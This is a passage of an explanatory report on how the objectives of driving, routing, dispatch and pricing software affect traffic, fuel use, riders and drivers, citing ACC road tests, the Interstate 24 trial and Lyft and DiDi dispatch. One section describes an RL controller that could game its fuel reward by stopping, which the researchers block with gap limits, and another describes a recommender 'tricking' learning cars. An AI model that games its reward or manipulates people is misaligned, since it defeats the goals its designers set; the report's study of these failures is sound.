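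Within the fleet, the selfish cars did better than those with the social reward. When Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward to a random tenth of the AVs, travel times fell by 3.5% for those cars and by 3.8% for the selfish ones. When they gave it to the tenth with the greatest effect on traffic, travel times rose by 0.2% for those cars and fell by 4.2% for the selfish ones. If only one company adopted the social reward, it could therefore lose passengers to a competitor.

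A company with a large fleet has a better reason to spread its cars across routes, because they delay one another. Suppose one company controls 400 of the 1,000 cars in Pigou's example and the other 600 drivers always take the narrow road. The table shows what the company would do under three objectives.

| Fleet's objective | Fleet cars on the narrow road | Average trip, fleet | Average trip, other drivers | Total for everyone |
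|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car's own time | 400 | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 1,000 minutes |
| The fleet's total time | 200 | 54 seconds | 48 seconds | 840 minutes |
| Everyone's total time | 0 | 60 seconds | 36 seconds | 760 minutes |

If the company minimised its own cars' total travel time, it would send half of them down the wide road and save everyone time, but other drivers would save twice as much per trip as its passengers. If it minimised everyone's total travel time, other drivers would save 24 seconds each and its passengers would save nothing, so no company would choose this for the sake of travel time alone.

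The middle option also has a weakness, because a passenger on the wide road takes 60 seconds and can see that the narrow one takes 48. The company could rotate its passengers between the roads so that each averages 54 seconds, but a passenger who left to drive alone would still average about 48. If enough people left, both the fleet and the benefit would shrink.

*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) models a market of this kind. Every day, drivers decide whether to drive themselves or join one of several fleets, based on each fleet's long-run average travel time and whether it has kept its promises. A fleet can give someone a slow route one day as long as it makes up for it on others.

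Early customers may also gain more than later ones. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated traffic in Manhattan and found that AVs arrived sooner than human drivers under every objective tested, but that their lead shrank as their share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%. A company that sells faster trips could therefore find its product getting worse as it grows, which would give it a reason to reduce the delays its cars cause one another. Whether it did so would depend on how travel time affects its profits.

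A charge like Pigou's would give the company a reason to count delays to everyone else as well. A public authority could also require a reward that counts those delays, if it had the power and could check the software. Either approach suits AVs better than navigation apps, because an AV follows the route its operator chooses, while a driver can ignore the app. Cornacchia and colleagues give drivers' freedom to ignore recommendations as one reason why today's navigation services can't reach the system optimum.

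### Steering cars without changing their objective

Another option is to leave every car selfish and influence what it learns. Carissimo and colleagues tested this on Braess's network with 100 to 900 learning cars. They scaled the travel times so that the average is 2 when everyone uses the link road and 1.5 at the optimum, when the cars split evenly between the two original routes.

Before each trip, a recommender sends each car a signal, which can be arbitrary, such as a colour. The car keeps a separate estimate of how good each route is for each signal, and usually takes the route with the best estimate for the signal it receives. The recommender has access to all these estimates. It looks for a signal for which one of the original routes currently has the best estimate, and changes the signal when the car's experience on later trips means this is no longer true. Sending the same signal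 every day would have no effect.

With 3 possible signals, the cars did about as well as with none. With 93, the average travel time came very close to the optimum, even with hundreds of cars. Random signals gave the worst results.

The method works because the recommender keeps the cars from learning that, at the optimum, a car taking the link road would have a travel time of 1.0 instead of 1.5. The paper calls this "tricking" them. Fully informed, rational drivers would ignore the recommender's signals and all take the link road.

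The method also assumes that the recommender has access to what every car has learned. Carissimo and colleagues call this assumption very restrictive and say it won't hold in practice. A company might have this information about its own fleet, but it could then choose the routes itself. For human drivers, a service would have to predict each person's beliefs from past trips. The researchers warn that the method could steer people towards goals other than shorter travel times, and that confusing people with more signals could make them easier to manipulate.

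## Automated speed control and the traffic behind it

Every time a car brakes, it affects the drivers behind it, and software increasingly decides when to brake. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), now common on new cars, holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap from the car in front. If each car in a line brakes a little harder than the one ahead, a slight slowdown at the front can bring cars further back to a halt, and the driver at the front may not know they caused it.

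### How a small braking action becomes a jam

Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph keeps a gap of 8 metres plus the distance it travels in 0.82 seconds, or about 26 metres. The car in front slows to 44 mph. At that speed the follower needs a gap 2 metres shorter, but it takes a second to react and another four seconds to slow down, so it gets 8 metres closer. It is now 6 metres too close and has to drop below 44 mph until the gap reopens. The next car behind therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed, and slows down even more.

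Eventually some cars stop. They set off again one at a time from the front, so the jam moves backwards along the road as a "stop-and-go wave", even though the cars move forwards. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 cars on a circular track formed one with no obstacle or bottleneck.

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it can grow. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use a simple rule to describe how a car with ACC accelerates:

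$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)$$

The gap term compares the actual gap $s$ with the desired one, which is a standstill gap $\eta$ plus $t_h$ seconds of travel at speed $v$. The speed term compares the car's speed with that of the car ahead. The numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to each. If the sensors had no delay, the general stability condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give would reduce, for this rule, to

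$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2$$

A controller can therefore damp waves by keeping a longer time gap or by responding more strongly.

### Commercial cruise control in road tests

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car followed set speed patterns, including sudden dips of 6 to 20 mph, and the test car followed it with ACC on. The researchers then fitted the rule above, with a sensor delay added, to each car's behaviour. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition is between 0.3 and 0.9, far below 2.

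One model was checked in a real line of traffic. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph, with ACC on its closest setting, and the lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. By the last car, the 6 mph drop in speed had become a 25 mph drop, and its ACC switched off because the speed had fallen below the system's minimum.

Korbmacher and colleagues attribute such results to manufacturers putting comfort and smooth driving first, which makes the systems slow to respond. The fitted numbers for that model show why comfort conflicts with stability. When the car ahead suddenly drops 6 mph, the speed term produces gentle braking of about 0.9 m/s². To satisfy the stability condition at the same short gap, the car would have to brake about three and a half times as hard, at 3.2 m/s². At the longest gap setting, 1.3 m/s² would be enough. Tuning a system for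 its own passengers does not favor harder braking or a longer gap for the sake of cars further back.

Track tests in Sweden and Hungary in 2019 gave similar results. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed them and found the commercial systems string unstable, though less so at longer gap settings. Human driving was more stable in these tests, with 87.5% of the estimates in the stable range. Other experiments have found human drivers unstable, as in the 2008 jam, and Gunter and colleagues caution that ACC, even if unstable, could amplify disturbances more slowly than people do. The tests show that these systems amplify waves, but not whether replacing human drivers with them makes traffic worse.

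Newer electric cars may do better, because their motors respond quickly. *Unlocking the Potential Congestion Relief from Electric Vehicles (EVs)* (Lapardhaja, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that instant torque and regenerative braking could let ACC keep shorter gaps and restore lost road capacity. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) also suggests that the drawbacks of ACC may not extend to electric cars.

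However, an electric motor doesn't guarantee stability. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that the ACC of a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable, although it could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. The control rule also matters. In *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) conclude that ACC can be string stable even without communication between vehicles.

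### One car on a ring road

Engineers can also design a controller to help the cars behind it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the circular-track experiment with just over 20 cars, one of them automated. Stop-and-go waves formed while people drove every car. When the automated car switched to a controller that kept a larger gap and evened out its speed, the waves largely disappeared. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) report in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that this work found a 15% cut in CO₂.

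That controller followed a hand-written rule, but other researchers later recreated the experiment in simulation and trained RL controllers to do the same job. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes building "altruism" into such a controller's objective by rewarding it for damping waves as well as for its own trip.

Traffic waves are easier for an automated car to smooth on a ring. Nobody can cut into the gap ahead of the car from another lane, and if the car fails to absorb a wave, it can try again when the wave comes back round. Ji and colleagues also estimate that the waves on the ring were about ten times as dense as on real roads, so there was more to smooth.

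### A reward that counts the cars behind

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In their simulation, the front car replays a trip recorded on that road. Behind it come one controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers. The controlled car observes its own speed, the gap and the speed of the car ahead, and receives delayed estimates of traffic speeds up to a kilometre further on. Its reward at each step is

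$$r_t = -c_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i \;-\; c_2\,a^2 \;-\; c_3\,[\text{gap outside limits}] \;-\; c_4\,\frac{h}{v}$$

Here $E_i$ is the rate at which car $i$ uses fuel, $n$ is 25, $a$ is the controlled car's acceleration, $h$ is its gap in metres and $v$ is its speed. The bracket equals 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 behind it | 0.06 | Save energy |
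| Squared acceleration | 0.02 | Comfort, and a further proxy for energy |
| Gap outside the limits | 0.6 | Stop the car from tailgating or falling far behind |
| Gap in seconds | 0.005 | Discourage large gaps within the limits |

The car's own fuel makes up only one twenty-fifth of the first term, so it has a strong incentive to keep the other vehicles from having to brake.

The gap terms prevent an obvious kind of reward hacking. The first term measures fuel per second rather than per mile, and a stationary car uses very little per second. Lichtlé and colleagues note that a car could do well on fuel and acceleration by stopping. They therefore penalise gaps outside the limits and override the learned policy when the limits are crossed. The car must accelerate if the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer, and must brake if, by a deliberately cautious estimate,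 it could reach the car ahead within six seconds.

Between those limits, a large gap reduces the controlled car's reward only slightly. Keeping four extra seconds of gap for one step loses 0.02 points, the same as braking at 1 m/s². The reward also has no term for anyone's travel time. If the controlled car keeps a six-second gap where a human driver would keep two, everyone behind it arrives four seconds later. With one controlled car in every 25, a line of 200 cars contains eight of them, and the last driver could lose 32 seconds.

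The researchers tested the controller on six recorded trips that it had not trained on. The table shows how much further all 200 cars together travelled per gallon when 4% of them used the controller.

| Recorded trip | No lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trip 1, free-flowing traffic | +4.3% | +6.1% |
| Trip 5, stop-and-go traffic | +17.1% | +8.4% |
| Trip 6, stop-and-go traffic | +20.0% | +15.4% |

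Lane changes are the main obstacle. The controlled car absorbs a wave by leaving a gap that shrinks while the cars ahead slow down, and a driver who moves into that gap uses it up. Lane changes halved the benefit on trip 5. But they also make better use of the road by filling gaps, and throughput was highest when they were allowed.

Even then, the 15.4% gain on trip 6 (about 13% less fuel per mile) came with a 5% loss of throughput. If 2,000 cars an hour arrive at a lane that can only just handle them, a 5% loss leaves 100 of them queuing after an hour. The reward does not include their delay, and it includes the fuel they burn while waiting only if they are among the 24 cars behind a controlled one.

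### The Interstate 24 test

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES drove 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the cars drove in the morning rush hour for five days, supervised by drivers, while the consortium tested several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project's general goal was to improve the freeway's energy efficiency by at least 10%.

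*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the RL controllers used in the test and reports that they smoothed traffic. Ji and colleagues list the result as a 12% to 16% cut in CO₂, compared with 35% for the same line of work in simulation. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller also reduced swings in speed in its lane.

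Researchers estimated the 12% to 16% using models that convert speed and acceleration into fuel use, so the figure depends partly on how well those models fit the cars on the road. The project team checked the models against a Toyota RAV4 on a test stand. A larger uncertainty is how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, because waves differ from one morning to the next and five days give few comparisons. The reward in the table above comes from a simulation study, and the controlled cars may have used a different version.

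### How large a gap is worth keeping

Ji and colleagues used the same cameras to estimate how much fuel smoother driving could save on ordinary days. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from traffic speeds on 40 weekday mornings in 2024. For each trip, they calculated a smoother one with the same start, end and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original car or fall more than a set distance behind it.

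With a maximum distance of 0.1 miles (160 metres), CO₂ emissions from passenger cars fell by 10% to 14%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29% to 36%. Even a distance of 0.02 miles (32 metres) cut CO₂ by 6% to 11%. A controller could therefore get much of the benefit without the gaps of up to 0.2 miles that some smoothing methods need. In earlier field experiments, large gaps encouraged other drivers to cut in and impatient drivers behind to tailgate.

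The smoothed car itself saves this fuel and arrives no later, as long as no other driver cuts into the gap ahead of it. Each driver who cuts in delays the car by about two seconds and may force it to brake, which can start a new wave. The calculation leaves out cut-ins and assumes full knowledge of the traffic ahead. A real controller has to predict that traffic, so it would probably save less per car. Ji and colleagues nevertheless consider their figures conservative, because several smoothed cars could reinforce one another.

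Owners may not save enough to want the feature. A buyer who dislikes being overtaken can turn it off, and the drivers behind, who also benefit, cannot pay to keep it on. Smoothing is a positive externality, unlike the delay a car causes others on a crowded route, so drivers provide too little of it. Trucks are more promising to start with, because smoothing would cut their CO₂ emissions by 26% to 32% and the fuel savings go to the operator. A public authority could also pay for smoothing, but it would have to decide how much delay to accept for the fuel saved. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues chose a flow-smoothing controller as one of the examples for their proposed Reward Reports, which record such choices.

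### Eco-driving at traffic lights

Controlled cars can also save fuel at junctions by adjusting their speed to the lights, which is called eco-driving. Suppose a car is 300 metres from a light that will turn green in 30 seconds. At 50 km/h it arrives after 22 seconds and waits for 8, while at 36 km/h it arrives as the light changes and doesn't have to stop. The car loses no time, but a driver behind it who wants a turning lane that already has a green arrow may lose up to 8 seconds.

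Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, trained RL controllers for this task and simulated a million traffic scenarios at 6,011 junctions with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. If every car used eco-driving, CO₂ emissions at junctions would fall by 11% to 22%. If 10% of cars used it, the reduction would be a quarter to a half as large, because human drivers behind a controlled car also drive more smoothly.

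The study found that eco-driving did not reduce throughput and was as safe as ordinary driving on indirect measures of crash risk. The throughput result suggests that queues did not grow, but some drivers, such as those waiting to turn, could still have been delayed.

### From one road to a whole city

Simulations have overstated the benefits of cruise control before. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which congestion almost vanished once 20% of cars had a particular type of ACC. The systems manufacturers later sold behaved differently from the simulated ones and amplified waves in the tests above. The gap between 35% in simulation and 12–16% on Interstate 24 is a milder case of the same problem.

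Results from one real road don't transfer easily either. On Interstate 24, the average CO₂ saving that Ji and colleagues calculated ranged from 2.5% to 17.5% depending on the day. It was lowest on a morning when an incident had closed several lanes, because a car would need an unreasonably large gap ahead of it to smooth out such a long, deep slowdown. The same calculation for a motorway in Italy gave about 3%, but they warn against comparing the two because the Italian recordings covered barely half a mile.

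The benefit to a city also depends on how much of its traffic the result applies to. If stop-and-go traffic on freeways produced a tenth of the city's road emissions, a 12% cut there would lower the total by 1.2%. Eco-driving applies at junctions, but about 70% of its benefit came from 20% of them, and that 20% changed considerably as more cars took part. A trial at a few junctions with a few equipped cars could therefore lead a city to choose the wrong junctions for a larger programme.

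City streets also have less room for long gaps. *ACC, Queue Storage, and Worrisome News for Cities* (Lapardhaja, Godier and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to rush-hour queues when most drivers rely on ACC. If each car in a slow queue takes up 10 metres of road instead of 8, a queue of 50 cars grows from 400 to 500 metres. The extra 100 metres may make little difference on a freeway, but on a city street it can block the junction behind, including for buses and pedestrians outside the queue.

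## Dispatch and pricing in ride-hailing and robotaxi fleets

Ride-hailing software decides which car picks up which passenger, and often sets the fare and the driver's pay. Each trip leaves a car in a new place, so each match affects how long later passengers wait. A company whose objective is revenue or completed trips can do well by that measure while some districts have hardly any cars, because neither measure counts people who have given up requesting rides.

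### How a dispatcher values a location

The simplest dispatch rule sends the nearest free car to each rider. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from a rider and driver B is 2 minutes away, so B gets the trip. A moment later, a second rider, 5 minutes from B and 10 from A, requests a car. Only A is free, so the two pick-ups take 12 minutes in total. With the drivers swapped, they would have taken 8. The example comes from *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes dispatch at the US company Lyft. Lyft collects requests for a few seconds, scores every possible match and picks the combination with the highest total score.

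Since 2021, the score has included the value of the place where a trip leaves the driver. The software estimates $V(s)$, the amount an average driver at a given place and time $s$ will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. The score of a match is

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\bigl(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

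where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ is the probability of a cancellation, $d$ is the length of the trip, $s'$ is the destination and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose $V$ is $55 at a driver's current location. One rider wants a $15 trip to the outskirts, where $V$ is $50, and another wants a $12 trip to the centre, where $V$ is $60. If we ignore cancellations and discounting, the trip to the outskirts scores 10 and the trip to the centre scores 17, so the driver gets the cheaper trip. The rider going to the outskirts loses little if other cars are free, but has to wait if cars are scarce.

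The same formula favours people leaving the outskirts, because a driver there gives up less by moving. A $12 trip from the outskirts to the centre scores 22. The formula therefore mainly disadvantages people travelling to low-value areas, such as those going home late. On Lyft's map of San Francisco at night, only downtown offers drivers high earnings.

After each match, the software moves its estimate towards the result:

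$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the $12 trip to the centre raises the value of the starting point from $55 to $56.70. A waiting driver earns nothing, so the value of the driver's location falls slightly every four seconds. In the simplest version, a place with no drivers gets no updates. Lyft reduces this problem by combining estimates for overlapping areas and times.

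*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method used by the Chinese company DiDi. Its score weights the fare and the change in location value separately, can subtract a penalty for a long pick-up, and multiplies the result by the probability that the trip goes ahead. The method also discards matches for which this probability is too low. This saves drivers wasted journeys, but it could exclude riders in places where people often cancel because cars come from far away.

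### Trials at Lyft and DiDi

Lyft and DiDi tested new dispatch software by switching whole cities back and forth between it and the old software. Giving the new software half the drivers in a city wouldn't be a fair test, because both halves share the same riders and streets.

In Lyft's month-long trial, the share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues conclude that riders, drivers and the company all gained, but their results table doesn't include drivers' hourly pay.

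DiDi's two-week trial in five cities had smaller effects, and they varied with the size of the market.

| City | Total driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| I (large) | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II (large) | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV (medium) | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V (small) | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI (small) | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by requests | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The weighted average is positive, although riders in both small cities completed fewer trips. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that minimising pick-up distance already works well where cars and riders are sparse. DiDi switched software every three hours. Lyft's figures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so DiDi's trial may have mostly measured the transition.

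The same pattern can occur within a city. Suppose riders in the centre make 900 of 1,000 unsuccessful requests and riders on the outskirts make the other 100. If a new dispatcher cuts failures in the centre to 720 and raises those on the outskirts to 150, the total falls by 13%, as it did in Lyft's trial. Lyft's published results don't include a breakdown that would rule this out.

### How a district can lose its cars

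Long waits discourage requests, and software that predicts demand from past requests may then send fewer cars. Whether this becomes a downward spiral depends on how impatient riders are.

Suppose a company has 200 cars and serves two districts, north and south, each with 400 potential riders an hour. The average wait in minutes is 1,000 divided by the number of cars in the district, so 100 cars give a wait of 10 minutes. Everyone who requests a car gets one, and trips stay within their district. The company regularly divides its cars between the districts in proportion to the latest requests. By chance, the north starts with 110 cars and the south with 90. The table shows what happens in the south if each minute of waiting puts off 3% or 6% of potential riders.

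| Update | Cars, 3% put off per minute | Requests an hour | Cars, 6% put off per minute | Requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 267 | 90 | 133 |
| 1 | 96 | 275 | 85 | 116 |
| 2 | 98 | 278 | 75 | 82 |
| 3 | 99 | 279 | 57 | 0 |

The chance difference disappears if riders are patient. If they are impatient, they soon stop requesting cars in the south, and the next update removes the cars that remain there. The company's service figures then look perfect because the south has no unsuccessful requests.

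A small gap grows if a district that loses 1% of its cars loses more than 1% of its requests. The same is true for a dispatcher that estimates drivers' earnings, as Lyft's does, if fares are equal. When requests fall faster than the number of cars, the remaining drivers earn less and the district's value falls. When requests fall more slowly, the remaining drivers are busier, the value rises and the software sends cars back. Lyft's estimates for Miami rose on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce.

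In the example, the company loses too. With all 200 cars in the north, it provides 280 rides an hour, compared with 320 if it splits them evenly. The cause is exo-feedback, and a model that included riders' reactions would avoid the loss.

Better prediction doesn't help if the south has only 200 potential riders an hour. With impatient riders, an even split then provides 240 rides, while sending every car north still provides 280, more than any other split. Software that maximises completed trips would therefore correctly send every car north, leaving the south without service.

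Outsiders can rarely check whether this happens. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of ride requests in the last quarter of 2025. The public filings hide the number of trips in each census tract, so outsiders cannot compare neighbourhoods. The percentage also leaves out people who saw a long wait and closed the app without requesting a ride.

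A high overall fulfilment rate could also hide poor access for disabled people. If wheelchair users made one request in 100 and a company served none of them, it could still fulfil 99% of all requests. A dispatch system that optimizes only for earnings could avoid these trips because boarding takes time. For a driver who makes $30 an hour, five extra minutes means $2.50 in lost earnings.

### Prices by neighbourhood and by customer

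A pricing system built to increase profit is likely to charge more where people have few alternatives, even if it has no data on income or race. Suppose a driver costs $10 a trip, and 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods would pay $15. If the fare rises to $18, the company loses 50 riders in the neighbourhood with good buses, and its profit there falls from $500 to $400. In the neighbourhood with no buses, it loses only 10 riders, and its profit rises from $500 to $720.

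Demand does seem to vary in this way. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) reviews evidence that riders respond little to price in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars. As a result, minority neighbourhoods bear a disproportionate share of ride-hailing taxes.

Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* says a study of Chicago found higher Uber and Lyft fares for trips tied to lower-income and nonwhite neighbourhoods. Profit-seeking software could cause this, but so could a shortage of nearby drivers. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics. Comparing trips with the same pick-up time and driver supply would help separate the two explanations.

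Consumer Reports tested ride-hailing prices with 174 volunteers in March and April 2026. On 30 routes that the volunteers priced remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers checked the same Lyft route in the same minute. Most starting fares were either about $12.93 or $14.99, but after discounts the prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

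Much of that spread came from discounts, which both companies admit to personalising. They deny using personal data to set base fares and attribute the differences to market conditions that change by the second. Lyft added that dozens of people checking one route could have raised the price, but experts consulted by Consumer Reports doubted this. The test didn't control for driver supply or the precision of riders' locations. It shows that people get different prices for nearly identical requests, but can't establish that the software estimated what each person would pay.

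### What drivers earn under algorithmic pay

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, which separated the driver's pay from the passenger's fare. Uber had previously kept a fixed 25% of the fare. Binns, Stein and colleagues (*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, 2025) examined the change using data that 258 UK drivers had obtained from Uber, covering 1.5 million trips.

| Measure | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
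|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Pay per hour of driving fell by 3%, while pay per hour logged in fell by 14%, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Uber pays drivers only from when they accept a trip until they drop the passenger off. Extra drivers on standby shorten passengers' waits at no cost to the company, so it has no reason to include the drivers' waiting time in its objective. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

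Uber told the BBC, in *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, that it did not recognise the figures and that its average share had been stable for years. The study's data partly support the second claim, since Uber's mean share per trip was still 25%, although the median had risen to 29%. But Uber kept a larger percentage of more expensive fares, so the mean share per trip understates its share of total fares. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, the mean share is 25%, but it receives £13 of the £40, or 32.5%.

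Binns and colleagues attribute the new variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, but say their design can't isolate its effect on drivers' pay or waiting. Drivers told the researchers that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The sample also came from people who had signed up with a workers' organisation.

US evidence suggests the same but is more limited. Consumer Reports matched riders' and drivers' receipts in Portland, Oregon, and calculated that the companies kept 43% to 49.5% of each fare. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed about 50,000 trips by only three drivers and found that Uber kept more than half the fare on some rides (The Rideshare Guy, *Weekly Roundup*). Uber has called Sherman's earlier findings on its share of fares misleading (San Francisco Public Press, *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*).

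An algorithm that sets pay could learn the lowest amount each driver will accept. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch raised this possibility in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), but said there was no evidence that Uber did so and that its secrecy made this impossible to check.

Robotaxis may put further pressure on drivers' pay. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower earnings. Testing the union's claim would require comparing earnings in similar areas with and without Waymo cars.

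### Empty driving and public transport

Cars drive empty between passengers. This delays other road users, but operators don't have to account for the delay when they dispatch cars or set fares. Young, Allen and Wang (2026) found in *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* that human-driven ride-hailing cars in Toronto covered more than 3 million km a day in 2025, and that about a third of this distance was without a passenger. An older estimate of that share for the US is above 40%.

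Robotaxis have not yet done better. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed 86 million miles that Waymo reported in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars had a passenger for 53.6% of that distance. Empty driving fell from 5.1 to 2.8 miles per trip as the service grew.

Much of that improvement has since disappeared. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California rides fell by 3% from the previous quarter while its mileage rose by 18%. The share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, according to CPUC data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Together, these figures imply about 3.9 empty miles per ride. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, or that the pause in freeway trips had left cars badly distributed. The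 data can't distinguish these causes from a dispatcher that sends cars towards expected demand too readily.

In a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis in San Francisco, letting them stop at the kerb between trips reduced the distance they drove (Hubbard, 2026, *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*). A legal limit on empty driving can be less effective. In a model Hall describes, companies met such a limit by cutting fares in the crowded centre, which attracted more trips and made congestion worse. A fee on each solo trip worked better.

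Ride-hailing adds empty mileage, but its effect on total traffic is less clear. Some riders would otherwise have taken a bus, while others sell their cars because they can get a ride instead. Hall cites an analysis of many studies whose estimates of the effect ranged from −38.9% to +146% for public transport use and from −4.5% to +29% for travel times. The averages for both were close to zero.

Those studies cover human drivers, and cheaper robotaxis could have a larger effect. Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, reports on a review of 195 estimates in which miles driven increased by an average of 5.95%. These estimates do not measure current robotaxi traffic. San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's request to expand (CPUC, 2026), but the regulator approved the expansion in August.

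### Fairer matching and what it could cost

One proposal in Hall's review is to cap, in dollars, the difference between the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. A company could then raise its profit only by providing more trips. A percentage cap would be weaker, because the company could still earn more by raising fares. Even under a dollar cap, a company that wants more trips can have a reason to stop serving a quiet district.

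A minimum level of service addresses that directly. In the example where the south has 200 potential riders, a rule could require at least 80 cars there. The south would get 50 rides an hour and the north 200, for a total of 250 instead of 280. The company would lose 11% of its trips, and the average wait in the north would rise from 5 minutes to just over 8. A minimum based on past requests would fail, since the district that most needs protection may not have had any. The rule has to use population or another measure that the service doesn't affect.

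Fairness-aware matching can also even out drivers' incomes by adding a bonus to the match scores of those who have earned less. Suppose driver A has averaged $18 an hour this week and driver B $24. A is 6 minutes from a rider and B is 2, and the score subtracts 40 cents per minute of pick-up time. Without a bonus, B's score is $1.60 higher. A bonus of 50 cents for each dollar of the hourly income gap adds $3 to A's score, so A gets the trip and the rider waits four minutes longer. With a bonus of 20 cents per dollar, B would still get the trip. Evening out incomes over a week adds less to riders' waits than doing so over an hour, because there are more chances to give the lower earner trips where both drivers are about equally close.

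However, equal incomes aren't always fair. Drivers who turn down many trips may earn less by choice, and a bonus would reward them for it. In the UK data, drivers whose pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. But some drivers told Binns and colleagues that they accepted bad trips because they feared Uber's software would otherwise offer them fewer.

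DiDi's match score already has room for extra penalties, so adding one for unfairness would be technically simple. But the Lyft and DiDi trials compared efficient dispatchers with older ones and did not test fairness rules, so they don't show how much such rules would reduce efficiency. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that requests compete for scarce drivers and that improving one measure usually worsens another.

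Companies could instead guarantee drivers a minimum income without changing how they match drivers with riders, as research from NYU Stern proposes in place of minimum-pay laws. If the guarantee covered all the time drivers spend logged in, unpaid waiting would become a cost to the company. The company might then limit how many drivers can log in, which would raise pay for those it admits and leave others without work.

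## Who chooses the objective, and how outsiders can check it

Companies and their engineers set most of the objectives described so far, such as the penalty for a crash or the value of sending a car to the outskirts. The people affected rarely have a say. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue that this becomes a political problem when one company's cars fill a city, because the company then in effect decides what good driving is and which burdens the public has to bear.

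### The argument about private control of roads

Learned behaviour can have surprising effects. While a fleet is small, other road users can adjust to it or complain. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues compare three ways in which self-driving cars could arrive: a city launches its own service, several start-ups apply for access to particular districts, or one giant company reaches the market first. In the third case, they regard training the cars without accountability as "a proprietary claim on public infrastructure", because the company is experimenting on roads that everyone has to use.

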